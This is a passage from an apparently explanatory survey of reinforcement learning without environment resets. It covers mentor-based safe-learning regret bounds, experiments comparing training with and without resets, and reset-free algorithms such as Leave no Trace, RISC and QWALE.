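The algorithm keeps a list of candidate mentor policies, each with a weight. It asks the mentor in randomly chosen rounds and lowers the weight of every policy that would have answered differently. In the other rounds, it picks a policy according to the weights. It takes the action that policy recommends if the mentor has already recommended the same action for a close enough input, and otherwise asks the mentor.

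The weights keep mistakes rare, and the check for similar inputs limits the harm from each one. For inputs described by n numbers, the total regret over T rounds shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). If n is 1 and T is a million, the regret is 0.01 and the learner asks 100,000 questions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

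An agent could avoid catastrophe and still achieve very little. *Avoiding Catastrophe* left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a single lifetime with irreversible actions while asking fewer and fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues prove in *Safe Learning* that it can.

In this setting, the agent's actions determine which states it reaches, there may be infinitely many states, and nobody resets the environment. Regret is the difference between the mentor's total reward and the agent's when both start from the same state. If the mentor reaches a state where reward stays high forever ("heaven") and the agent reaches one where it stays low forever ("hell"), the agent's regret is almost T, the number of time steps. Local generalization now also requires that if the agent uses the mentor's answer from a similar state, the next-state probabilities are close to those the mentor's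 answer for the current state would produce.

The proof turns an ordinary learner into a safe one in three steps, called reductions:

1. Start with a predictor that sees the mentor's answer at every step. Let it ask at only k of T steps on average, chosen at random, and learn from those alone. Its expected number of mistakes rises by a factor of at most about T/k.
2. Add the rule "if the state is familiar, act; otherwise, ask". A state is familiar if it lies within a distance ε of an earlier state where the mentor recommended the action that the agent is about to take. Each remaining mistake then adds at most L · ε to the risk.
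3. Show that an agent with a low enough total risk also earns nearly as much as the mentor. This step doesn't change the algorithm.

In the last step, Plaut and colleagues split the regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from taking worse actions in the states the agent reaches. A single mistake could put the agent in a bad state for the rest of its life, a loss of up to T, so the first part is at most T times the total risk. The agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the bound on risk therefore applies to any kind of harm that satisfies local generalization.

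For example, suppose states lie on a line of length 1, there are two actions, L is 1, and a predictor that saw every answer would make at most one mistake. For a million steps, the theorem sets k to about 31,600 and ε to 0.001.

| Stage | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Predictor that sees every answer | 1 mistake |
| Predictor that asks at about 31,600 random steps | 32 mistakes |
| Same predictor with the familiarity rule | 0.032 total added risk |
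| Agent earning rewards of up to 1 per step | About 32,000 lost reward |

The agent therefore loses at most about 3% of the largest possible reward. In general, for states described by n numbers, both the regret and the number of questions are at most on the order of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The exponent is below 1, so both per-step averages shrink to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states.

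### What the guarantee costs

The exponent approaches 1 quickly as the number of dimensions n grows. The table gives the bound for a million steps, leaving out logarithms and constants.

| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Bound on regret | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 32% |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 201/202 | 934,000 | 93% |

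With ten dimensions, the bound allows the agent to lose about half of all possible reward and to ask for help at about half of all steps. Lowering the bound to 10% would take 10²² steps, which at one step per second is more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions, although a good description of its contents might need fewer numbers.

The bound is so weak because the agent has to ask about enough states to make the others familiar. If familiar means within 0.1, ten questions might cover a line of length 1, but a ten-dimensional cube of the same width needs on the order of 10 billion. Traps are not the main reason the bound is weak. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier regret bound by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, even though it assumes that every error is recoverable.

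These are upper limits, so a real agent could do much better. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it wouldn't have to ask about the whole space. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because building the list of candidate policies takes too much computation. The algorithm also requires the agent to observe the full state and to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's.

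### Whether a suitable mentor exists

Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one, and an agent that matches it is no safer. In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If there isn't one, "perhaps that application should be avoided altogether". This is a reasonable rule for deciding where to use the method, but it leaves out tasks whose dangers nobody understands yet.

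Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor only needs to know one safe action in the current situation, not recognise every danger. This is easier than checking an agent's proposals and blocking the dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues consider blocking the better approach if the mentor can do it reliably, because it interferes less with the agent. But they expect that in complex environments, people will often avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is strange and complicated, and might not see the danger if an agent proposed it.

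A mentor also has to answer in time. In both of Plaut and colleagues' models, the agent sees the answer before it acts, and the environment doesn't change in the meantime. They argue that asking for help suits systems that already work alongside people, such as AI surgeons supervised by a doctor or an autonomous car with a backup driver. The doctor may have time to consider a question, but a driver who has to take over half a second before a crash probably doesn't.

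Mentors can also be expensive or unavailable. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that can decline to act instead of asking. Declining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but could lose any amount. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs and declines when an input looks too unfamiliar. Its average regret per step shrinks to zero if the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, but the bound again gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows. The method also needs a safe way to do nothing, so it could suit a program that reads X-rays and can refuse to give a diagnosis, but not a car at speed, which can't stop making decisions.

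An agent could also learn from accidents that are bad but not final. In *Safe Learning*, Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful with food after serious food poisoning, though their model does not include this kind of learning. Cohen and colleagues compare a mentor to parents who try to arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake might break an arm but not a neck. By the time the parents step back, the child should know enough to judge which unknown risks are too dangerous to take.

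### When similar states are not equally safe

Local generalization fails if two states look alike but an action that is safe in one is fatal in the other. Suppose the risk of cancer rose abruptly for spots larger than 3 mm. An agent that compared spots by size alone would treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots as nearly the same, and might wrongly apply the answer for one to the other without asking the mentor.

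Plaut and colleagues reply that the description of the states would be at fault. A better description would place the two spots far apart, because the difference between them matters. The agent only needs a way to measure how far the current state is from the nearest relevant state it has asked about, which they argue is easier than building a full description. It doesn't need to know the value of L. They also prove that without local generalization, catastrophe can be unavoidable even when the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn.

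The reply shows that the agent needs some assumption of this kind, but not how to satisfy it. To measure distance correctly, the agent must already be sensitive to the differences that make an action fatal, including some it has never encountered. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm in effect needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. They also say it is an open question whether existing detectors measure the right kind of distance. If a detector misses a fatal difference, the agent acts without asking, even if the mentor knows the safe action.

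## Experiments that take the resets away

Proofs show what a learner could lose in the worst case. To measure how much resets matter in practice, researchers train the same algorithm on the same task with and without them. Learning without resets is usually slower and often fails, even in tasks where every mistake can be undone.

### An early comparison

*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) compared learning with and without resets in small simulated worlds, most of them grids in which the agent sees only the squares around it. In the hunting task, the agent must pick up an axe and then catch a deer. In the salad task, it must gather lettuce and carrots and combine them. It receives a reward of 100 each time it finishes and nothing otherwise. In the episodic version, the world restarts after each success or after 200 steps, while in the other version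 the agent has one long life. Co-Reyes and colleagues regularly tested both agents on the same 100 separate tasks, so their results measure what the agents had learned rather than the reward they collected during training.

The agent with resets solved 12% of the salad tasks, and the agent without resets solved none. The agent without resets spent much of its life in corners or in areas with no ingredients. It could have left at any time, but with no rewards nearby it had nothing to learn from.

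Co-Reyes and colleagues mainly studied which properties of a world make it easier to learn without resets. One is an easier start. In the hunting task, they added tame deer that walk towards the agent. Once the agent has eaten those, only deer that run away are left, so the task becomes harder as the agent improves.

The other property is change that doesn't depend on the agent. When salad ingredients kept sprouting in new places during training, the agent without resets solved 70% of the test tasks, and an agent that also had resets solved 95%. The test tasks did not have this extra growth. A changing world puts the agent in new situations even when the agent does nothing useful, which is part of what a reset does.

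In a third task, the agent makes an axe from wood and metal that other workers carry. An agent acting at random took 908 steps on average to earn its first reward. It took 657 steps when the workers moved around more and 407 when they tended to come towards it. But agents learned less when there was too much change, with random events having a 50% chance of happening at each step rather than 10%.

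### Five simulated bodies without resets

Wan and colleagues ran a larger test with five simulated bodies: a snake-like swimmer, a humanoid that has to stand up from the floor, an arm that reaches for a target, an arm that pushes an object, and a four-legged "ant". They removed all resets and trained four standard algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) for ten runs of 3 million steps each. The reaching arm got a new target every 50 steps and the pushing arm's object was moved to a new place every 100 steps, but each arm continued from its current position.

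All four algorithms learned to push the object reasonably well. TD3 and SAC usually learned to reach the target, but PPO mostly failed. DDPG learned a decent policy for reaching the target but lost it in half of its runs. With the swimmer, the humanoid and the ant, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most runs.

To find out whether the missing resets were to blame, Wan and colleagues brought them back at random, with a probability of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 at each step. They measured the improvement as

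(r_resets − r_random)/(r_none − r_random) − 1

where r_none is the final reward per step without resets, r_resets is the best result among the three reset rates, and r_random is what an agent earns by acting at random.

| Body | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370% | 465% | 1,384% | 9% |
| Humanoid standing up | 35% | 47% | 201% | 13% |
| Reaching arm | – | 1% | 5% | 3% |
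| Pushing arm | 2% | −1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ant | 37% | 46% | 150% | 34% |

The dash marks where the algorithm without resets did worse than random actions, so the percentage has no meaning. With the swimmer, resets made SAC's lead over random actions nearly 15 times as large. The percentages are high partly because the results without resets were poor. Choosing the best of three reset rates also favours resets, but it could hardly explain a fifteenfold difference.

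Wan and colleagues found two causes. The first is weak exploration. In one run with DDPG, the humanoid's torso stayed at nearly the same low height for a long time. The humanoid could physically get up, but the algorithm did not try enough different movements to learn how. Random resets moved the humanoid out of that position.

The second cause is that the set of possible states can be unbounded. The angle of the swimmer's front segment drifted from 0 to −50 radians, or about eight full turns, in the first million steps. The body is in the same position after each full turn, but the network receives a different number and has to learn what to do again. Resets kept the angle near zero.

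Wan and colleagues tested this explanation by wrapping the angles to keep them between −π and π. Without any resets, this improved DDPG by 1,608%, TD3 by 347% and SAC by 1,027%. Much of the swimmer's gain from resets therefore came from correcting a poor description of its state. Designers can fix that kind of problem without changing the learning algorithm or resetting the agent.

The reaching arm hardly needed resets in this test, but a similar arm did in Farrahi and Mahmood's *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025). They moved the target only after the arm reached it, and gave a reward of 100 for each success but nothing for getting closer. When they stopped returning the arm to its starting position every 50 steps, SAC failed or learned much more slowly in most of ten runs. The arm often stayed still or got stuck at the limit of its joint. The different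 rewards probably explain why the results disagree, since an arm that earns more as it gets closer has less need to explore.

Farrahi and Mahmood traced the failure to the agent's value estimates, which guide its actions. They switched off SAC's bonus for acting unpredictably and gave the agent new random estimates at every step. The arm kept moving and sometimes reached its target. When they instead kept one set of random estimates fixed, the arm never reached its target in the second half of the run. An agent that has learned from only a few positions can get stuck in the same way, because its estimates settle and it stops visiting the positions that would change them. Farrahi and Mahmood then made the policy more random whenever performance stalled or fell. This restored the lost performance, and it also worked on a real robot.

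### Resets also spread information faster

Resets do more than improve exploration. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) separated two effects of resets in a 120-by-120 grid. The goal was 40 steps from the start and gave the only reward. The agent moved at random throughout training, so nothing it learned could affect where it went.

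Resets helped this agent find the goal sooner, as they would help any random walker that tends to wander off. Zhou and colleagues also measured how long Q-learning took to find a nearly optimal route, and resets shortened that time by an even larger factor at every reset rate they tried.

The extra gain comes from how Q-learning passes information about the reward back from the goal to the start. The penalty in the harvest example moved back in the same way, one day with each death. Resets cut off long, roundabout attempts, so the attempts that reach the goal are more direct, and the information moves further towards the start with each success. It moved further when resets were more frequent, but very frequent resets still slowed learning overall because the agent rarely reached the goal before the next reset.

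In a second grid, with a cliff and occasional gusts of wind, frequent resets slowed random search but still sped up learning. Resets helped a neural-network learner drive a car out of a valley when the valley was deep and the only reward was at the goal, but not when the valley was shallower or the agent lost a point at every step. An agent that can easily find useful feedback therefore loses less when it has to learn without resets.

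### When falling is cheap

Some agents learn in one continuous run but are still reset when they fall. Wan and colleagues tested five walking or running bodies this way. When a body fell or flipped over, the simulator deducted 10 points and put it back at the start, but there was no time limit. They trained each algorithm twice, once counting the rewards after a reset and once ignoring them, then ran both policies for 10,000 steps.

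The policies that counted later rewards usually earned more and fell more often. With SAC, for example, the humanoid policy that counted later rewards earned 8.0 per step and needed about 164 resets, while the one that ignored them earned 6.2 per step and needed between one and two.

A learner that ignores rewards after a reset treats a fall as the end of all reward, so it should give up a lot of speed to stay upright. If it counts those later rewards, it loses only 10 points and a little time when it falls. The humanoid's 164 falls reduced its reward by about 0.16 points per step, much less than it gained from its riskier gait. The dangerous shortcut in the household example had the same advantage, because each fall quickly returned the robot to the start.

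Farrahi and Mahmood observed an extreme case with a one-legged hopping robot. It learned to dive forward, fall and restart repeatedly, because diving is faster than hopping. In most runs, it collected more reward per step than a robot trained in separate episodes. But it collected less than 1,000 points between falls, while a robot that stood still would have collected about 1,000 in an ordinary episode. Farrahi and Mahmood corrected this by removing the constant reward for staying upright and subtracting 500 points for each fall.

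These policies would do badly in a single lifetime. SAC's humanoid fell about once every 61 steps, and if it couldn't get up, the first fall would end its lifetime. The humanoid that had learned to ignore later rewards fell only about once every 7,000 steps. Training in one continuous run therefore doesn't by itself make an agent careful, because the agent learns to accept falls if they reduce its reward only slightly during training.

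Many of the falls were also unnecessary. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty for a fall from 1 point to 100, the humanoid trained with SAC went from 215 resets to about 2, and its reward per step, not counting the penalty, stayed at 7.6. The higher penalty did not always help. With SAC, the two-legged walker needed more resets on average, though the number varied widely between runs.

Wan and colleagues also let agents decide when to reset. This worked about as well as automatic resets in many cases, but not for the humanoid. With DDPG, the humanoid agent triggered a reset on nearly a third of all steps and received less reward than a random policy does with automatic resets.

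### Looking further ahead

An agent needs a high discount factor to take distant losses into account, but a high discount factor can make learning much harder. Wan and colleagues raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999, which lengthens the horizon 1/(1 − γ) from 100 steps to 1,000. For the humanoid with automatic resets, this cut the algorithms' lead over random actions by 42% to 75%. Results on most other tests also got worse, although TD3 and SAC did several times better with the swimmer.

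Adding 100 to every reward was even more harmful. In a task that never ends, this does not change which policy is best, but it makes all the values much larger. With the humanoid, three of the four algorithms ended up doing worse than random actions.

Reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward, removed almost all the harm from the extra 100 points and reduced the humanoid's losses from the higher γ to between 3% and 13%. But it helped less in the tests without any resets. When the humanoid had to stand up, SAC lost 51% of its lead at the higher γ with centering and 56% without. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithms had not solved these tasks even at γ = 0.99, and a longer horizon makes them harder still. A high γ thus remained a serious problem in the tests without resets, where an agent has the most reason to look far ahead.

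Across the 15 simulated-body tests, centering improved results by an average of 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO, but nearly all of SAC's average gain came from the swimmer.

### A game that never restarts

The tests so far involve one body performing one task. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more demanding test, AgarCL, based on the online game Agar.io. The agent controls a round cell that grows by eating food pellets and smaller cells, and must avoid larger ones. The reward is the change in the cell's mass.

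The agent has to keep changing how it plays. Its cell starts with a mass of 25 and loses 0.2% of its mass every second. The cell slows down as it grows, and at a mass of 1,000 it moves about a fifth as fast as at the start. The view also zooms out, which changes how everything looks. A large cell can split and throw half of itself at faster prey, but larger opponents may then eat the pieces.

If an opponent eats the agent, the agent returns with a mass of 25, but the rest of the arena stays as it was and the opponent keeps what it has eaten. Death is therefore a setback that the agent can recover from within the same continuing world.

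Mohamed and colleagues trained PPO, SAC and DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning) on the full game with eight opponents. After 160 million frames, none had learned an effective policy in ten runs. Their average final rewards were 8 for PPO, 22 for SAC and 4 for DQN, compared with 0.06 for random actions.

In one smaller version of the game, the pellets lie along a square path and there are no opponents. The three algorithms scored between 285 and 398 with resets, compared with 682 for a human player, but only between 0 and 2 without resets. An agent that left the path and lost sight of it struggled to find it again.

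When the pellets were scattered over the whole arena, PPO learned without resets and scored about 4,000, compared with 7,200 for the human player. With half as many pellets, its score fell to 144. Plentiful food partly made up for the lack of resets, as new ingredients did in the salad task.

Mohamed and colleagues also tested whether an agent has to keep learning. They made the full game easier by adding pellets, then froze PPO's policy after 32 million or 48 million steps. The frozen policies played well at first but eventually collapsed. With only four opponents, the policy frozen at 48 million steps did not collapse.

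Ordinary PPO, which kept learning throughout, also began to decline before 100 million frames. Three methods designed to preserve a network's ability to learn scored higher on average, but their results varied enormously between runs. None of the three learned much when food was scarce. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the main obstacles are probably exploration and working out which earlier actions led to a reward.

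### Tuning for a lifetime that happens only once

Every learning algorithm has settings that someone has to choose, such as the learning rate and the amount of exploration. Researchers usually decide how long the agent will live, run that lifetime many times with different settings, and keep the settings that did best. In *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, Mesbahi, Mastikhina and colleagues (2024) point out that this is possible only in a simulator. In a real building, the agent's lifetime would be over before anyone knew which settings worked best.

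Results depend heavily on the learning algorithm's settings. In AgarCL, PPO often failed completely when Mohamed and colleagues used settings that had worked well in another version of the game. Even a minimal search for good PPO settings took at least 324 runs per experiment. Researchers also have no natural period to optimise for when an agent is supposed to run forever. Settings that work well for 400,000 frames of an Atari game often differ from those that work well for 200 million. For the full AgarCL game, Mohamed and colleagues therefore reused settings from a shorter version without resets.

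This kind of search lets the designer start over many times with new settings, even when the agent gets no resets during a run. Wan and colleagues, for example, report each algorithm's results with the settings that produced the most reward at the end of its 3 million steps.

Mesbahi and colleagues propose choosing the settings using only the first k% of the agent's lifetime. This is a fairer test, but it still needs many runs of that early period, and it can favour the wrong settings if harm comes late. In the harvest example, a nine-day trial would favour settings that make the agent harvest heavily, because the stock doesn't collapse until day 10.

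### Mistakes that stay final

Most of these experiments leave out irreversible mistakes, which matter most in a single lifetime. Wan and colleagues wanted environments without traps, so they excluded the one-legged hopper from their tests without resets because it can't stand up after a fall. They kept the ant, but let its legs bend further so that it could turn itself back over. Their results therefore measure how much resets help a learner whose mistakes are all reversible.

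The other designs have similar limits because they keep some resets. Farrahi and Mahmood removed the timed resets but kept the ones that follow a fall. In Zhou and colleagues' cliff world, an agent that falls loses 100 points and returns to the start. Their agents "without resets" also begin again each time they reach the goal.

In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) let the agent make mistakes that it could not undo. They trained a simulated robot arm to put objects on plates and other receptacles, starting from two large models that had already learned from human demonstrations. A new task began every 80 steps, but the scene did not always return to its starting arrangement.

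| Steps between scene resets | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65% | 65% |
| 320 | 37% | 25% |
| 2,560 | 0% | 2% |

The percentages are success rates after training. Part of the problem was the arm's starting position. The demonstrations usually began with the arm in a standard place, and the models did badly when it started elsewhere. Moving only the arm back before each task raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points with a reset every 320 steps and by 10 points with a reset every 2,560 steps.

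The remaining problem was largely mistakes the robot could not undo. Objects gradually spread out until some fell off the table or lay beyond the robot's reach, and it could no longer complete the tasks that needed them. When Wu and colleagues also reset the scene whenever this happened, SpatialVLA's success rate rose from 14% to 64%. This method was still one of the two best when they limited every method to 1,000 resets, so the gain did not come simply from resetting more often. But to detect when an object was out of reach, they used exact positions from the simulator, which a real robot would have to work out from its cameras.

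Less frequent resets also had a benefit. After the same amount of practice, SpatialVLA succeeded 64% of the time with overlapping objects if the scene had been reset every 320 steps, compared with 55% if reset every 80. The untidy scenes it had created were useful practice, as long as the objects stayed within reach.

Even these experiments don't measure how much an irreversible mistake would harm an agent that has only one lifetime. Wu and colleagues trained on 64 copies of the environment at once, and even with the rarest resets, lost objects came back within 2,560 steps. The researchers also measured success in newly arranged scenes, so an object that the robot had knocked off the table during training was back in place for the test.

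## Algorithms designed to learn without resets

An agent can learn without external resets by practising both the task and how to return to its starting state. Other algorithms use experience from a similar environment, or simulate the future before acting. All of them face the problem that some states may be inescapable, and an agent may not be able to recognise such a state without entering it.

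### A reset policy that can veto actions

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies together. The forward policy learns the task. The reset policy learns to return to a starting state, and earns more reward the closer it gets. Both learn from the same pool of experience. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The forward policy proposes an action a in the current state s.
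2. The reset policy estimates Q_reset(s, a), the reward it could expect if it took over after that action.
3. If the estimate is above a threshold Q_min, the agent takes the action. If not, it abandons the attempt without taking the action.
4. After an abandoned attempt, or after a fixed number of steps, the reset policy tries to get back to the start.
5. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the agent calls for an outside reset.

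If the reset policy receives a reward of 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is its estimated chance of getting back. A threshold of 0.4 then blocks any action that would leave the agent with less than an estimated 40% chance of getting back. In a small grid world with inescapable squares, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced outside resets by 78%, and the agent took no longer to solve the task.

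Failing to return N times does not prove that a state is a trap, since the reset policy may not have learned the way back yet. A larger N avoids some unnecessary resets, but a trapped agent then spends longer learning nothing.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies. An arm that could knock a puck out of its own reach eventually got as much reward as an ordinary learner, with half as many outside resets. A cheetah-like body running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and ended with a higher reward, because it spent less time stuck at the bottom. In another test, the arm used 64% fewer resets than if it had been reset after every attempt. Allowing four return attempts instead of one cut the number by a further factor of 2.5, to about a seventh of the original, but lowered the arm's reward by up to a quarter.

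Learning to return to the starting state also helps when every mistake is reversible. In a game of swinging a ball into a cup, an agent with only a forward policy never learned to catch the ball from below. Once the ball was in the cup, the agent earned the most reward by leaving it there, so it got no more practice. An agent with a second policy for returning to the start tipped the ball out and tried again.

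### Why the first fall still happens

In the household example without the ramp, the reset policy would try to return to the dock. Before the robot has fallen down the stairs, its estimate for the risky shortcut is a guess based on other places it has been. If the guess is too high, the robot falls, and the estimate drops only after it has tried to get back and failed. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset.

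The method partly protects the agent from unfamiliar dangers by training many networks to estimate Q_reset, each with different random initial weights. Their estimates tend to differ for states the agent has not seen. Suppose five networks estimate the chance of return at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the agent stops when the chance is below 0.4. It would stop if it used the lowest estimate but continue if it used the average, 0.48.

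This caution is a response to unfamiliarity, but most unfamiliar states are harmless. Unlike an agent with a mentor, this one can't ask about an unfamiliar state, so it must either enter it or turn back. In the grid world, agents that used the lowest or average estimate stopped exploring and failed the task when the threshold was high. But with only one network instead of several, the arm failed to learn to push the puck and still needed many resets.

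The method also treats all outside resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts as no worse than pushing a block out of reach.

### Standard algorithms when resets become rare

Sharma and colleagues measured how the performance of SAC, a standard algorithm, changes as the interval between resets grows from 1,000 steps to 200,000. In one test, SAC controlled a cheetah-like body on an endless plain, where resets should make no difference because the body can keep running. Performance still fell sharply. They attribute this to errors building up along a very long chain of value estimates, each of which depends on the next. When they broke the chain by counting only the immediate reward at every thousandth step, performance recovered.

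The same correction did not help a simulated fish that had to swim to a target. The fish has to swim away from the target before it can practise reaching it again, just as a robot that has closed a door has to open it before it can practise closing it again.

Several algorithms therefore give the agent a second objective between attempts. They differ in where it goes:

| Algorithm | Where the agent goes between attempts |
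|---|---|
| Forward-backward | Back to a starting state |
| R3L | To states it has rarely visited |
| VaPRL | To practice positions that get harder as the agent improves |
| MEDAL | To states that appear in demonstrations |

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes MEDAL, which trains a classifier to tell demonstrated states from those the agent visits on its way back. The agent tries to visit states that the classifier can't distinguish from the demonstrated ones. Since demonstrations cover the whole route to the goal, the agent practises from both easy and hard positions.

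### How far the reset-free methods fell short

Sharma and colleagues' benchmark has six simulated tasks: moving a mug, closing a door, inserting a peg, operating kitchen equipment, picking up a light bulb with a four-fingered hand, and walking to targets in a pen. Agents got a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, while a comparison learner got one every 200 to 1,000. The table gives each final policy's average score from a fresh start. The maximum score is 1 on the first three tasks, and the other tasks use different scales.

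| Method | Mug | Door | Peg | Kitchen | Light bulb | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with few resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −2,705 | −239 | −1,041 |
| Forward-backward | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −2,733 | −242 | −986 |
| R3L | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 | −2,639 | 729 | −186 |
| VaPRL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – | – | – |
| SAC with frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,204 | 2,029 | −42 |

VaPRL needs demonstrations, which were not available for the last three tasks. The reset-free methods did well with the mug and the door but made almost no progress with the peg or the kitchen. R3L did much better than the other reset-free methods at walking and with the light bulb, but still did much worse than the learner with frequent resets.

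The door task also shows that an agent can learn a good final policy without earning a good lifetime score. SAC with few resets failed every final test but earned 0.37 per step during training, while the forward-backward method passed every test but earned 0.33. The agent is rewarded when the door is closed, so SAC could collect reward by leaving the door alone, whereas the forward-backward agent kept opening it to practise. VaPRL earned the most during training, at 0.57 per step, so an agent can recover the reward it loses to practice within its lifetime.

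Learning without frequent resets also made some policies more robust. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from positions all over the table, the score fell by 37% for the learner with frequent resets, 14% for the forward-backward policy and 2% for VaPRL's policy.

Researchers have since used the approach on real robots. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) describes a robot that learned four manipulation tasks from camera images by practising each task and how to undo it. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, includes forward and backward policies, which were enough for a robot to learn to move an object between two bins.

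None of these return policies solves the problem of traps. Sharma and colleagues allow for traps by giving the agent a limited budget for outside help and ending training when it runs out. In *When to Ask for Help*, which uses this setting, the agent asks for help when it is stuck and learns to avoid such states. Like the agent in *Leave no Trace*, it learns much of this from getting stuck. Meinert and colleagues point out that the benchmark still includes outside resets, so its results don't show how an agent would learn without any.

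### Letting the agent decide when to turn round

Most of these algorithms switch between practice and return after a fixed number of steps. Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*, let the agent switch earlier if it is confident that it could reach its current goal, whether that is the task goal or the starting state. Their method, RISC, learns a score

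F(s, g) = γⁿ

where n is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state s to goal g. At a γ of 0.99, a goal 20 steps away scores 0.82. On attempts where early switching is allowed, and after a minimum length, the chance of switching at step t is

P(switch) = F(s, g) · (1 − βᵗ)

When β is 0.9, an agent 20 steps from its goal has about a 53% chance of switching at the tenth step if the minimum length allows it. The second factor stops the agent from turning back and forth in a small area it already knows.

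RISC also changes how the agent updates its value estimates when it switches direction. Some methods treat a switch as the end of the run and count no reward after it. The value of a state in the forward direction then depends on where the agent turns round, which changes throughout training. RISC instead adds the estimated value of continuing. When Patil and colleagues removed this addition, performance fell considerably, and removing early switching caused a smaller drop. The correction that helped the cheetah also cut off later rewards, but only once every 1,000 steps, whereas RISC may switch much more often.

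RISC was tested on four of the benchmark's tasks and was the best or joint best reset-free method on three. It matched or beat the learner with frequent resets on the door and peg tasks, which no method had solved without frequent resets in 2021.

But RISC may be a poor choice where mistakes are final, because it explores more aggressively than *Leave no Trace*. *Leave no Trace* turns the agent back when its estimated chance of returning is low, whereas RISC waits until the agent is likely to succeed before changing direction, so the agent spends more time where success is uncertain. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a problem in environments with irreversible states, which their tests did not include.

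### Practising from wherever the last attempt ended

A reset policy can be hard to learn even for a robot that starts from a large pre-trained model. Wu and colleagues trained one such model, SpatialVLA, both to do its tasks and to put misplaced objects back on the table. With an outside reset every 2,560 steps, this extra training worked no better than the outside resets alone. A variant that could also move objects onto other receptacles did not learn any of the tasks. Putting objects back was as hard to learn as the original tasks, and the robot could still lose objects while practising it.

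Changing the timing of outside resets helped more. Wu and colleagues reset the scene every 320 steps early in training and every 2,560 steps afterwards. The success rate rose to 40%, compared with 14% when resets were rare throughout. An agent may therefore need fewer resets once it has some skill, but this schedule assumes that it can first practice safely.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Find Something You Can't Do* that a robot able to tidy any scene might already have most of the skill it is supposed to learn. Their robot instead leaves things where they are and looks for another task it can attempt from there. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, identifies possible tasks and later judges from before-and-after pictures whether the robot succeeded. The robot favours tasks it has recently failed. If it succeeds at one possible task 90% of the time and at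 another 40% of the time, it picks the second about 86% of the time.

Across eight tasks on a real robot, the success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and people had to restore the scene 30 times, or about once every 12 minutes. Fang and colleagues had defined beforehand which tasks were possible in which scenes, so the robot did not have to discover this. These definitions can keep the robot from attempting an impossible task, but it can still make mistakes while attempting a possible one.

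### One attempt with earlier experience

*You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that has to complete a task just once, in an environment that differs from the one it learned in. The paper calls this single-life reinforcement learning. One example is a robot searching a building after a disaster. The robot already knows the building, but it meets new obstacles and cannot go back to the entrance for another try.

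Continuing to train the old policy during the attempt often fails because the agent's value estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states. If the agent overestimates the value of one of these states, it may wander there for a long time, with no reset to bring it back.

Chen and colleagues' method, QWALE, rewards the agent for returning to states like the better ones in its earlier experience. It trains a classifier to tell old states from new ones, giving each old state and action a weight of

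w(s, a) = exp( Q(s, a) − b )

where Q is the value learned in the old environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and b is the value of the agent's current state and action. If b is 0.5, an old state worth 0.9 has a weight of about 1.5 and one worth 0.2 has a weight of about 0.7. The agent then receives an extra reward of

−log( 1 − q(s) )

where q(s) is the classifier's estimate of how likely it is that state s comes from the old data. The bonus is 2.3 when the classifier is 90% sure and only 0.1 when it puts the chance at 10%. Because better states have more weight in training, the bonus draws the agent towards the goal as well as back to familiar ground.

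Chen and colleagues tested QWALE on moving a mug from a new position, crossing a flat plane in a strong wind, running over hurdles, and closing both a microwave and a cabinet after practising each separately. Each agent had up to 200,000 steps. The table shows how many of ten runs succeeded.

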